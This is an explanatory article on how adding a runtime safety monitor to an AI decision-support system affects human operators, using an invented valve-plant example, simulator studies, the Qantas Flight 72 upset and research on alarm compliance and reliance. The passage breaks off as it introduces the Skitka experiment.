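# Side effects of adding a safety monitor to an AI decision-support system: complexity, training and reduced operator involvement

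## How a safety monitor changes an AI decision-support system

An AI decision-support system gives information or recommendations to an operator, who makes the decision and must act when the advice fails. Operators include pilots, air traffic controllers, clinicians, and staff in power-grid and process-plant control rooms. A safety monitor is a separate layer that checks the AI's inputs, internal state or outputs and triggers a response when one of them crosses a limit. It may warn the operator (an alert), block the recommendation, or start a handover, in which the operator takes over a task from the automated system.

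Engineers add monitors because they cannot test a machine-learning model thoroughly enough to trust it on its own. The monitor catches some of the model's errors, but it also gives the operator a second machine to understand and takes over part of the checking that kept the operator familiar with the process. The overall system becomes safer only if catching those errors reduces risk more than these side effects increase it.

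### The work before and after the monitor arrives

In a hypothetical process plant, an AI model recommends settings for the valves that control cooling water. Without a safety monitor, sensors send temperatures, pressures and flow rates to the model, which computes a recommendation, such as opening a valve to 60 per cent. The operator compares this with the plant displays and their own sense of what the plant needs, then accepts, changes or rejects it and sets the valve.

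*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation, puts a system like this at the "advice" level of autonomy, where people review the output and must actively accept any suggested action. Adelard considers advice harder to check than information. An operator can usually verify a fact another way, but can seldom find out why a model has suggested an action. Without a monitor, safety therefore depends mostly on a check that is difficult for the operator to make.

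With a monitor that covers every stage, the same recommendation passes through more steps:

1. Before the model runs, the monitor compares the sensor data with the conditions for which engineers designed and tested the AI.
2. While the model runs, the monitor reads signals from inside it, such as a confidence value.
3. Once the model has produced a valve setting, the monitor compares that setting with fixed limits.
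4. If any of these checks fails, the monitor shows an alert, withholds the recommendation or hands the task to the operator.
5. The operator looks at the plant displays, the recommendation (if there still is one) and the monitor's status, and decides.
6. If the operator rejects the recommendation, or never receives one, the operator works out what the plant needs and sets the valve unaided. This last step is manual intervention.

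The monitor changes what the operator sees at step 5 and how much independent checking the operator still does there, but the AI makes as many mistakes as before. An alert gives the operator a reason to doubt the AI's output. Operators can easily mistake the absence of an alert for approval, but it means only that no signal crossed a limit.

This layout also appears outside nuclear plants. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common design for power grids, railways and air traffic management. Continuous monitoring of the AI's behaviour is one of the design's eight core functions.

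### Environment, health and behaviour monitors

A monitor can rarely be a simple, trustworthy program that works out the right answer and compares it with the AI's. Adelard explains that if conventional software could determine the correct output for every input, the plant would use that software instead of the AI. A monitor therefore has to check for signs of trouble, and Adelard sorts monitors into three kinds by where they check. Its report is an engineering analysis and contains no trial with operators, so it can show why a monitor might fail but gives no failure rates.

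An environment monitor checks the AI's inputs and the surrounding conditions. It triggers when these leave the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which engineers intend the system to work. In the valve plant, it might raise an alert when the river water feeding the cooling system is colder than any in the training data. Adelard identifies two difficulties. The first is that many domains can't be described by easily checked numbers such as a temperature. "Suitable lighting" for a camera, for example, is simple to specify but very hard to test automatically on a given image. The second is that the training data partly determine where the model works well. A detector for unfamiliar inputs has to be trained on those same data, so it has many of the AI's own assurance problems.

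The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that second difficulty in more detail. A neural network learns only the features its training task requires. If a new situation differs in some respect that never varied during training, the network may represent it the same way as the old ones, and a novelty detector that uses this representation will miss the difference. Engineers can hold back some known novelties and test the detector on them, but they cannot establish before deployment that these resemble the novelties the system will meet. Adelard discusses the option of restricting the AI to a narrower domain that software can check reliably, but this gives up part of the reason for using AI. For now, Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect inputs unlike the training data.

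Health monitors read the model's internal state. They trigger when the model seems uncertain, either because its confidence value is low or because its recommendation swings widely when the inputs change only slightly. Their weakness is that they are not independent of the model, so a fault in it can corrupt the recommendation and the confidence value together. Adelard warns against treating such a value as a probability and says that operators should not rely on it. The National Academies, by contrast, ask that every machine-learning component report a calibrated uncertainty, so that outputs given 99 per cent confidence are correct 99 per cent of the time. The two positions are closer than they appear, because calibration holds only while the data resemble those used for calibration, and a monitor matters most when they no longer do. For catching failures, Adelard's caution seems the better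 guide.

The third kind, the behaviour monitor, checks the AI's outputs and triggers when a recommendation breaks a bound or rule that engineers have fixed in advance, such as a minimum cooling flow. Adelard's examples include interlocks on valve positions in a cooling system. These checks can be simple and independent of the AI, which makes them the easiest of the three to trust, but they miss plausible errors. If the plant needs the valve at 60 per cent and the AI recommends 40, and both values are within the permitted range, the monitor does not trigger. Tighter bounds would catch more of these errors but would also reject some good recommendations. In some applications engineers can do better by testing the recommendation before anyone uses it, for instance on a digital twin (a running computer model of the plant). This works where conventional software can judge a solution that it could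 not have found.

Few studies have measured how such monitors perform together. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) ran one test on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used a similar but not identical three-way split. The first monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with a permitted approach path. The second compared brightness, saturation and two other image properties with the training images. The third read values from the network's last layer before the output. In Adelard's terms, the first two are environment monitors and the third is a health monitor.

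The model made an error on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic test images. With all three monitors running, the system flagged errors on 9.7 per cent of the images, so its coverage (the share of the AI's unsafe outputs that a monitor flags) was about 48 per cent. It also raised false alarms, rejecting correct outputs on 31.1 per cent of the images, or about two in five of those the model had handled correctly.

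The researchers then degraded the images with effects such as blur, fog and noise, and the results support Adelard's concern about health monitors. Under the heaviest noise the model failed on 81.6 per cent of images, and the health monitor caught only about 6 per cent of those failures, compared with about 20 per cent of failures on the ordinary images. The image-property monitor caught every failure under the same noise, but only because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues deliberately chose simple detectors, and more sophisticated ones may well do better. They conclude that the monitors reject too many images for safety-critical use. No operator took part, so the test does not show how people respond to what the monitors flag.

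### Where the limits lie

A monitor needs a boundary, and Adelard uses three regions to describe where the boundary should go. All three are sets of operating conditions. The operational envelope covers the conditions that the plant expects in normal use. The safe region covers the conditions in which the system remains safe, and engineers derive it from an analysis of the plant's hazards. The effective region is the one in which the supplier's specifications and tests show that the AI performs well. Writing *O*, *S* and *E* for the envelope, the safe region and the effective region, the design should satisfy

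*O* ⊆ *S* ∩ *E*,

so that in normal use the system is always both safe and effective.

Suppose conditions in the valve plant drift out of the envelope. If they stay within both the effective and safe regions, the AI still gives good advice and the system may recover without anyone stepping in. If they leave the effective region but not the safe one, the recommendations become poor but not yet dangerous, and the monitor should already intervene. If they leave the safe region, the monitor must detect it and raise an alarm.

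Nobody can draw the effective region accurately, because a model's performance does not decline smoothly towards an edge. The model can fail on odd cases deep inside a region where it passed its tests, and engineers may be unable to show that the effective region contains the whole envelope. They therefore have to use judgement to set the monitor's limit. A limit close to the envelope produces early and frequent alerts, many of them unnecessary. Moving it towards the edge of the safe region reduces the number of alerts but leaves the operator less time to respond to each.

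### Why the fallback is usually a person

Adelard notes that every monitor needs a recovery strategy, since detecting a problem does not solve it. In conventional engineering this often means moving to a safe state, switching to a backup system, or both. For example, an aircraft or a reactor can have a simpler controller that takes over when the main one fails. Adelard thinks this is unlikely to be possible for an AI component, because engineers chose AI for a task that conventional software could not do, which also rules out a perfect monitor. The person supervising the system therefore usually has to take over.

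There are exceptions. Where the AI only improves on what older software already does, the older software can stay as a backup, and Adelard counts this in favour of using AI there. Some processes also have a setting that is safe whatever happens. In the invented plant, fully open cooling valves might work for a while if overcooling does no harm. But a default setting like this is only a temporary measure, and somebody still has to find the right setting.

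According to Adelard, human supervision works as a fallback only if the operator can recognise that intervention is necessary and then bring the system to a safe state. Its example is the safety driver in a self-driving car, who must notice unsafe driving early enough to stop the car or avoid a collision. A monitor can do some of the noticing, but it does not help the operator bring the system to a safe state. Regulators are also unlikely to accept better explanations from the AI as a substitute for layers such as a monitor and human supervision. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes a joint exercise on AI that detects anomalies in reactor data. Participants concluded that explainability alone is insufficient where the safety stakes are high, and that several independent layers of protection remain the foundation.

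### What the operator needs in order to take over

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, use three concepts to describe a person's readiness to take over.

In the standard account by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, situation awareness has three levels. The first is perceiving what is happening, such as seeing that the outlet temperature is rising while the flow stays constant. The second is understanding what it means, perhaps that deposits are building up in a heat exchanger. The third is projecting what will happen next, such as the temperature reaching its limit in ten minutes. An operator can have the first level without the others, so correct readings on a screen do not guarantee that the operator understands the situation. An alert typically adds one first-level fact about the AI's advice, and the operator still has to work out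 the state of the plant.

A mental model is the operator's working understanding of how something behaves, used to interpret readings and predict what will happen next. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe several that an operator with an AI adviser needs, including models of the controlled system, of what the AI can and cannot do, and of the operator's own strengths and weaknesses. A safety monitor adds another, because the operator now has to know which signals the monitor reads, what it cannot detect, and whether an alert points to unusual inputs, an uncertain AI model or a forbidden output. In the valve plant, the monitor checks only whether a setting is permitted, so an operator who believes it checks whether the setting is right will read too much into the absence of an alert.

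The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been supervising automation instead of doing a task themselves are slower or worse at doing it manually. Within a shift, a supervisor who has not been following the process closely must rebuild an understanding of it before acting. Over months and years, skills fade without practice. The concept comes from research on automation that performs the task itself. An AI adviser leaves the decision with the operator, so the problem should be milder, but how much milder depends on whether the operator works through each decision or mostly approves what appears on the screen. A monitor might reduce the problem. Marot and colleagues, whose work Leyli-abadi and colleagues review, proposed an assistant for power-grid operators that raises an alarm in advance when its confidence in an action is low, so that the operator is not out of the loop when a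 difficulty occurs.

### The valve plant in numbers

The following figures for the valve plant are invented. They serve to make the arithmetic concrete and describe no real installation.

The AI issues 10,000 recommendations a year, about 27 a day. Of these, 100 are unsafe and 9,900 are sound. Without a monitor, the operator stops 70 of the unsafe recommendations, and the other 30 reach the valves. The plant then installs a monitor that flags 90 of the 100 unsafe recommendations (90 per cent coverage). It also flags 198 of the 9,900 sound ones (2 per cent), so most of its alerts are false alarms.

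These figures are optimistic for a monitor. The three monitors in the runway test reached about half that coverage and rejected sound outputs at nearly twenty times the rate. The optimistic assumption is useful for isolating the human side, because if the valve plant's risk falls less than expected, or rises, a bad detector is not the main reason.

The operator can be expected to stop 70 per cent of whatever the monitor misses only if they go on checking exactly as before, and there are four reasons to doubt that their work will stay the same. The interface becomes more complex, because the operator now has to interpret the monitor's status alongside the plant and the recommendation. Operators need more training to learn how the monitor behaves and fails, and to keep the ability to run the plant without advice. The plant needs new procedures that settle, for instance, who may override an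 alert and what to do while the AI is unavailable. The operator is also less involved in routine work, because the monitor now does some of the checking.

Reduced operator involvement affects manual intervention most directly. An operator who examines all 27 recommendations a day looks at the plant and works out a rough answer each time. This catches errors, keeps the operator's understanding of the plant current and gives them practice in deciding how to set the valves. Once a monitor is added, the operator has a reason to look closely only when it raises an alert. Suppose that months later the monitor raises an alert and withholds a recommendation during a disturbance that the AI was never trained for. The operator now has to find out what the plant is doing when it is hardest to read, decide what it needs and set the valves by hand, with an out-of-date understanding of the plant and little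 recent practice.

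## More information and more system states for the operator to interpret

Before the valve plant installs its monitor, each recommendation is either sound or unsafe, and the operator has to decide which. Once installed, the monitor can be silent, alerting or out of service, which makes six possible situations instead of two. The screen shows the operator only the monitor's state, and each state can occur with a sound or an unsafe recommendation.

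The valve-plant figures so far assumed that the monitor never stops working. Suppose instead that it is out of service for 2 per cent of the year's 10,000 recommendations, perhaps because technicians are updating it, and that it performs as before the rest of the time. Rounded to whole numbers, the year then looks like this:

| Monitor | Sound advice | Unsafe advice | Share of advice that is unsafe |
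|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 9,508 | 10 | about 0.1% |
| Alerting | 194 | 88 | about 31% |
| Out of service | 198 | 2 | 1% |

### The six situations in the valve plant

For about 95 per cent of the operator's year, the AI's advice is sound and the monitor is silent. For example, the AI recommends opening the valve to 60 per cent, the plant needs 60 per cent, and the monitor's status light is green. The operator has little to interpret in this state, as long as they do not mistake the green light for approval of the recommendation.

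The monitor can stay silent when the AI's advice is unsafe. If the AI recommends 40 per cent, which is permitted, when the plant needs 60, the monitor's light stays green. The operator can catch the error only by noticing on the plant displays that the outlet temperature is too high for 40 per cent to make sense, and nothing prompts them to look.

*The monitor alerts, but the advice is sound.* The river water is colder than any in the training data, so the monitor raises an alert. The AI's recommendation of 60 per cent happens to be right. The operator sees both and has to work out whether the cold water changes what the plant needs. It might, since colder water removes more heat. An operator who rejects the recommendation and chooses 45 per cent makes things worse.

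Suppose the AI recommends 20 per cent, which is below the minimum cooling flow, and an alerting monitor raises an alert. The operator knows that 20 per cent is wrong but not what the right value is. They also need to know why the AI recommended it, because if a faulty flow sensor misled the model, the same sensor may be feeding the displays that the operator is about to rely on. If the monitor withholds the recommendation instead of marking it, the operator can't see whether it was too high or too low.

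Suppose the monitor is out of service, so the light is grey, and the AI recommends 60 per cent, which is sound advice. The operator has to check the recommendation as they would have before the plant had a monitor, including anything they have since left to the monitor, such as whether the river temperature is within the tested range.

When the monitor is out of service, unsafe advice that would normally trigger an alert appears without one. The operator has to remember that the absence of an alert is then no evidence that the advice is safe.

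An operator can easily confuse a silent monitor with one that is out of service, because neither gives an alert. But in the table, a recommendation is about ten times as likely to be unsafe when the monitor is out of service as when it is silent. That factor depends mainly on coverage. It would be about two if the monitor flagged only half of the unsafe recommendations and its false-alarm rate stayed at 2 per cent. So the higher the coverage, the more it matters that the operator notices when the monitor is off.

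### What the operator has to interpret

When an alert appears next to a recommendation, the operator has to resolve the conflict between the two. The monitor usually provides no alternative setting, so an alert is not much like a second opinion from a colleague.

The AI and the monitor may also give reasons for their outputs. The AI might attribute its 60 per cent to a rising outlet temperature, while the monitor might attribute its alert to a river temperature outside the tested range. Both can be correct, because the first reason is about the plant and the second is about the model. To combine them, the operator has to judge whether cold river water would lead this model to a wrong setting, which takes some knowledge of how the model behaves. Adelard expects that operators may have to become "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose an AI's faults from their symptoms, which is a different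 skill from running a cooling system.

Confidence values add a number that looks easier to read than it is. Many neural networks give each option a raw score and then convert the scores into shares that add up to one. Suppose the model scores three valve settings 4, 2 and 1. The usual conversion raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

*e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*² + *e*¹) ≈ 54.6 / 64.7 ≈ 0.84,

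so the screen shows 84 per cent confidence in the top option. If the scores had been twice as large (8, 4 and 2), the ranking would be the same and the screen would show 98 per cent. The shares would also add up to one if none of the three settings suited the plant. An operator who reads 84 per cent as "wrong about one time in six" may therefore be far off, unless the value is calibrated for current conditions. A monitor that triggers when confidence drops below some threshold passes this difficulty on to the operator, who has to judge how worrying a low value is.

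Limits may also change during operation. The minimum cooling flow depends on how hard the plant is running, so a recommended valve setting of 40 per cent might be permitted at half load but forbidden at full load, where it would trigger an alert. During a change of load, the limit shifts while the operator is looking at it. A fixed limit would be much easier to learn, but engineers would have to set it for the most demanding conditions, so it would reject plenty of good advice at half load.

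### Mode error and automation surprise

In human-factors research, a mode is a machine state that changes what the machine's signals mean or what its controls do. A mode error is an action that would suit another mode but not the one the machine is in. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something the operator did not expect and cannot readily explain, often because its state changed without the operator noticing.

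In the valve plant, a mode error could begin when technicians take the monitor out of service overnight. The morning operator overlooks the grey light, sees a recommendation with no alert beside it, and gives it the quick glance they normally give recommendations the monitor hasn't flagged. That habit may have been defensible while the monitor was running. With the monitor off, it leaves the plant less protected than before the monitor was installed, because the operator used to check recommendations more carefully.

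A changing limit could cause an automation surprise. For example, an operator might have accepted the AI's recommendation of 40 per cent all morning. The plant then goes to full load, the minimum flow rises, and the monitor starts withholding the recommendation. The operator sees only that the AI's panel has gone blank, and may spend the next few minutes looking for a software fault while the plant is short of cooling water.

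Each added state gives operators more chances to make both kinds of error. How often these errors occur depends on the display, the training and the time available, and can't be determined by reasoning about an invented plant.

### The control-room simulator experiments

The closest control-room evidence comes from a programme run by Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and partners including the Danish software company Hugin Expert. The programme tested AI support without a separate monitor, so any conclusion about monitors is an inference from how people cope when a control room gains another source of guidance.

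Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the set-up: a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde, with 80 alarms and 92 volunteers in four equal groups. Most of the volunteers were master's students in chemical engineering, and each had an hour of training followed by an hour of scenarios. The groups differed in the support they received:

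- Group 1 had alarms in no order of priority, and procedures on paper.
- Group 2 also had paper procedures, but colours marked each alarm as high, medium or low priority.
- Group 3 had the coloured alarms and read the procedures on a screen.
- Group 4 had everything that Group 3 had, plus an AI decision-support system. It detected the fault early, described the possible consequences and gave a shortened list of steps with suggested control values.

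Every participant went through three scenarios. In the easiest, a tank's pressure controller failed and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the next, the nitrogen supply itself failed and the operator had to switch to a backup that started slowly. In the hardest, a temperature controller failed, alarms flooded the display, and the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The researchers recorded the simulator logs, tracked participants' eye movements, measured pulse and skin conductance, and used questionnaires to assess workload and situation awareness. During each scenario, they also asked participants what was happening and what they expected next.

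In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared participants who had AI decision support with participants who did not. The AI group reacted and recovered faster, set the controls more accurately and reported a lower workload, but it scored lower on situation awareness. The AI group also opened fewer of the displays that show the plant's sections, so its awareness may have been lower because it looked at less of the plant.

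There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The comparison uses group averages, and the paper's abstract contradicts the result by stating that situation awareness increased. It also gives the number of participants as 47 but lists groups of 23 and 25, which add up to 48. Abbas and colleagues found that participants who acknowledged more of the AI's suggestions tended to have higher situation awareness, which does not fit well with the idea that using the AI lowers it.

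*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a fuller analysis published a year later, used data from 87 of the participants to estimate each group's probability of success with two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression. The two models' estimates agree fairly well on the easier scenarios but rank the groups differently on the hardest one.

| Group | Easiest scenario (Bayesian network) | Middle scenario (Bayesian network) | Hardest scenario (Bayesian network) | Hardest scenario (logistic regression) |
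|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unprioritised alarms, paper | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 2: prioritised alarms, paper | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 3: prioritised alarms, screen | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 4: prioritised alarms, screen, AI | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Amazu and colleagues emphasise the Bayesian network's result for the hardest scenario, in which the group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures did best and the AI group came third. They suggest that simple, familiar tools may work better in very complex situations. This is plausible, but the logistic regression puts the AI group first, and the Bayesian network's slightly better accuracy (89.5 per cent against 86) is hardly enough reason to prefer its result.

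In the hardest scenario, Group 2 made significantly fewer errors than Group 1 (p = 0.034). Moving the procedures to a screen made no significant difference to errors (p = 0.555), and nor did adding the AI to the screen procedures (p = 0.176). The researchers did not test Group 2 against Group 4. The data therefore support the claim that prioritising alarms helps people in an alarm flood, but they do not show that AI support makes people worse at handling one. Much of the AI's benefit did disappear in the hardest scenario. The AI group reacted and recovered significantly faster than Group 3 in the two easier scenarios, but in the hardest its only significant difference was that it acknowledged more alarms.

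Session notes in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) suggest why. The observers report that the AI's steps largely repeated the on-screen procedures. Participants who tried to follow both sometimes became confused and thought the two conflicted, and some of them then stopped using the AI. Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion straight away. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none of them managed to.

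The finding most relevant to a safety monitor is probably that people were confused by conflicts they saw between the AI and the procedures, even though the two were meant to agree. A monitor is designed partly to contradict the AI, and real conflicts are unlikely to be easier to handle than imagined ones. However, most participants were students with an hour's training, and experienced operators who know their plant might resolve such conflicts much faster.

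### Qantas Flight 72

Extra guidance can confuse people in a simulator, but the next example comes from a passenger flight. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when its protective software acted on a false reading. The account below draws mainly on *In-flight upset* (2011) by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigated the incident.

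The aircraft had three units that measured its motion and the surrounding air and sent the values to other systems. One unit began to send intermittent false values, or spikes, for all flight parameters, including the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the flight control computers lower the nose when they detect a dangerous value. Two minutes after the spikes began, the computers responded to false angle-of-attack data by commanding the aircraft to pitch down.

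The command lasted less than two seconds, and another, milder pitch-down came almost three minutes later, according to FlightGlobal. The upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

The computers' software filtered out most false angle-of-attack values, and the ATSB considered it generally very effective. But it could not handle several spikes from one unit that arrived 1.2 seconds apart. The faulty unit also failed to mark its data as invalid, according to the findings reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*. The ATSB noted in an interim report that the other two units were working correctly, so the aircraft had correct data available when it acted on the false values.

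All of this software was designed in the early 1990s and used no machine learning, but the case is still relevant because the pilots faced an automation surprise in which the safety function itself behaved unexpectedly. They received many messages at once, while a single faulty unit was sending bad values to several systems. When the nose dropped, they had to work out whether the aircraft had really come close to a stall or whether its protection was responding to something that had not happened.

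A monitor that reads the same sensors as the rest of the system could put a plant operator in a similar position. If a faulty thermometer reports that the river is freezing, the valve plant's monitor may withhold good advice, and the operator then has to find out whether the river, the thermometer, the AI or the monitor is at fault. The consequences should be milder, because this monitor can withhold a recommendation but cannot move a valve. The A330 accident does not justify flying without such protection. It was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and Airbus redesigned the algorithm afterwards.

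### When a monitor makes the task simpler

A designer could reply that this count leaves out the checks a monitor takes over from the operator. Without a monitor, a careful operator would have to check whether the river temperature is within the tested range, whether the model is behaving erratically and whether the setting respects the minimum flow. A monitor checks all three continuously and shows the result as a single light.

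The reduction can be large. If each of these three checks can pass, fail or be unavailable, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible patterns. A single light could be green when all three pass (one pattern), red when any of them fails (19 patterns), and grey when none fails but at least one is unavailable (seven patterns). Reading the three checks separately would be much harder for the operator.

The simulator experiments give this reply some support. Group 2, whose alarms were coloured by priority, made fewer errors than Group 1 during alarm floods, even though the colours gave the operator no new facts about the process. But the colours left every alarm on the screen, whereas a single light hides the checks behind it, so the result is better evidence for ranking information than for removing it.

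Whether one light is enough depends partly on what the operator did before the monitor was added. If they made those checks by hand, the light saves them work. But if nobody compared the river temperature with the training data, the operator now has an extra question to consider and alerts to explain. The grey state also has to be hard to miss, because unmonitored advice is much riskier than advice given while the monitor is running and raising no alert.

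How much the operator has to interpret depends even more on what they are supposed to do when the light turns red. If all 19 patterns call for the same response, such as ignoring the AI and following the manual procedure, the operator doesn't need to know which check failed. If the valve plant adopted that rule, it would discard 194 sound recommendations a year along with the 88 unsafe ones, and the operator would have to set the valve unaided 282 times. If the plant wants the operator to use the sound ones, it has to show which check failed and why, and the operator again has to weigh the AI's reasons against the monitor's.

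## How operators respond to alerts and to silence

An operator who has to weigh an alert against the AI's recommendation needs to know roughly how often alerts are right. In the valve plant, about 31 per cent of them are. That share depends on how rare unsafe advice is as well as on how good the monitor is, so it can fall sharply if unsafe advice becomes rarer, even when the monitor stays the same.

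### How likely an alert is to be genuine

The calculation needs three numbers: the base rate *b*, which is the share of recommendations that are unsafe, the monitor's coverage *c*, and its false-alarm rate *f*, which is the share of sound recommendations that it flags. An alert is genuine with probability

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* = 0.01, *c* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.02, this gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or about 0.31, which matches the year's 90 genuine alerts out of 288.

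The monitor's contribution is clearer in terms of odds. Before the operator looks at the monitor, the odds that a recommendation is unsafe are 1 to 99. An alert multiplies those odds by *c*/*f*, here 45, which gives odds of 45 to 99, or a probability of 31 per cent, as before. Silence multiplies the original odds by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*), about 0.1, so roughly one in a thousand of the recommendations that raise no alert is unsafe.

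If the supplier improves the AI so that it issues 10 unsafe recommendations a year instead of 100, and the monitor works as before, the monitor will flag 9 of the 10 along with about 200 of the 9,990 sound ones. Only 4 per cent of its alerts will then be genuine, so operators will have good reason to expect any given alert to be false. Genuine alerts will come about every six weeks instead of about every four days, while false alarms will be as frequent as before. To get the genuine share back to 31 per cent, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent without losing any coverage.

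An alert that is usually false can still deserve a careful check. Even a 4 per cent chance that the alert is correct is about 40 times the new base rate of 0.1 per cent, and an unsafe valve setting may do far more harm than spending a few minutes checking the plant displays. But an operator who has just dismissed twenty false alarms in a row may not reason this way about the next alert.

### Moving the threshold

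Many monitors compute a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold, so engineers can trade false alarms against coverage. Signal detection theory, the usual mathematics for this trade-off, can represent the scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for sound advice and one for unsafe advice. If the curves have the same width, coverage of 90 per cent with 2 per cent false alarms puts their centres about 3.3 standard deviations apart. Holding that distance fixed and moving only the threshold gives these results for the original 10,000 recommendations:

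| False-alarm rate | Coverage | False alarms a year | Unsafe advice missed | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 495 | 5 | 16% |
| 2% | 90% | 198 | 10 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 50 | 22 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 10 | 40 | 86% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent removes 148 false alarms but lets 12 more unsafe recommendations through without an alert. Lowering it again to 0.1 per cent removes only 40 more false alarms and lets another 18 unsafe recommendations through. Real scores rarely follow neat bell curves, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern that each further cut in false alarms lets through more unsafe recommendations than the last.

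The table alone isn't enough to set the threshold, because the effects of misses and false alarms also depend on how operators behave. A recommendation the monitor misses does harm only if the operator misses it too, and false alarms may change how the operator treats later alerts.

### Compliance and reliance

Human-factors researchers distinguish two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the monitor raises an alert, and reliance is assuming that nothing is wrong when the monitor is silent. An operator can show one without the other, for instance by investigating every alert while still checking every unflagged recommendation.

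It seems natural to expect false alarms to weaken only operators' compliance with an aid's alerts, and misses to weaken only their reliance on its silence. Joachim Meyer's work on warnings implied something like this. It would also be sensible behavior, because if an aid never misses a failure, its silence is trustworthy however many false alarms it raises.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the idea on 32 students and published a journal version in 2007. Each student tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. The student had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which changed every 30 seconds. An aid also monitored the gauge, but the study involved no AI adviser, so this is evidence about alarms in general.

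The gauge showed a failure in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group worked without an aid, and another had an aid that was always right. A third group's aid flagged all 40 failures but raised false alarms in 32 of the 40 normal trials. A fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but flagged only 8 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 60 per cent of trials, and the researchers told the students beforehand which kind of error to expect.

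| Aid | Alerts that were genuine | Detection score (*d*′) | Average response time to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The detection score measures how well the students separated failures from normal readings. It uses the same units as the distance between the two bell curves, and higher is better. Students whose aid raised false alarms did significantly worse than students with no aid, in both accuracy and speed. The miss-prone aid made no significant difference to either.

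Misses did not reduce compliance with alerts. Users of the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as users of the perfect aid. Users of the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert. They still agreed with 93 per cent of true alerts, so Dixon and colleagues infer that they were checking the gauge first. But they also agreed with 35 per cent of false alerts, so even with the extra time they did not check reliably.

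In the joystick task, false alarms apparently reduced reliance as well as compliance. The researchers measured tracking error early in each trial, before any failure or alert, when a student who trusted the aid's silence could have ignored the gauge. Average error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, 182 with the miss-prone one, and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, but the false-alarm group tracked significantly worse than the perfect-aid group, even though silence was equally trustworthy for both.

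An earlier eye-tracking experiment from the same laboratory supports the same conclusion. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while they flew a simulated drone with an aid that monitored the drone's system gauges. When the aid gave frequent false alarms, people looked more at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

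In later experiments, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, but the results for misses were mixed. In some experiments, misses reduced only reliance. In one that varied an aid's reliability between 55 and 100 per cent, misses also reduced compliance, though by less than they reduced reliance. Operators may therefore not give their full attention to the alerts that a monitor with low coverage does raise.

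The valve plant differs from Dixon and colleagues' laboratory in two ways that are likely to have opposite effects on how operators respond. The laboratory's false-alarm-prone aid interrupted students in 72 of 80 trials, and Dixon and colleagues suggest that the number of interruptions may explain some of the damage to reliance. The valve monitor raises fewer than one alert a day. But only 31 per cent of the plant's alerts were genuine, compared with 56 per cent in the laboratory. In a test with 122 airport security screeners, an explosives detector was right in 30 per cent of its alerts, about the same rate as in the plant, and the screeners ignored about half of its true alarms on difficult targets.

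When people can look at the underlying data, they tend to check doubtful alerts instead of ignoring them. The valve operator can look at the outlet temperature, but has no comparable display showing whether the AI model is still reliable when the river water is unusually cold.

Lower reliance on silence can be useful when an aid misses failures. The aid in Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm group never missed one, so watching the gauge during silence was wasted effort. A safety monitor does miss some unsafe recommendations, so an operator who distrusts its silence might catch one that a more trusting colleague would accept. This extra checking takes time and attention that the monitor could otherwise have saved.

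### The Skitka experiment

In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the group with the miss-prone aid overrode its silence in 95 per cent of the failures it missed. They expected misses, and silence was wrong in 32 of the 72 trials without an alert. The valve monitor's silence is wrong about once in a thousand recommendations. An experiment with less frequent misses gave a very different result.

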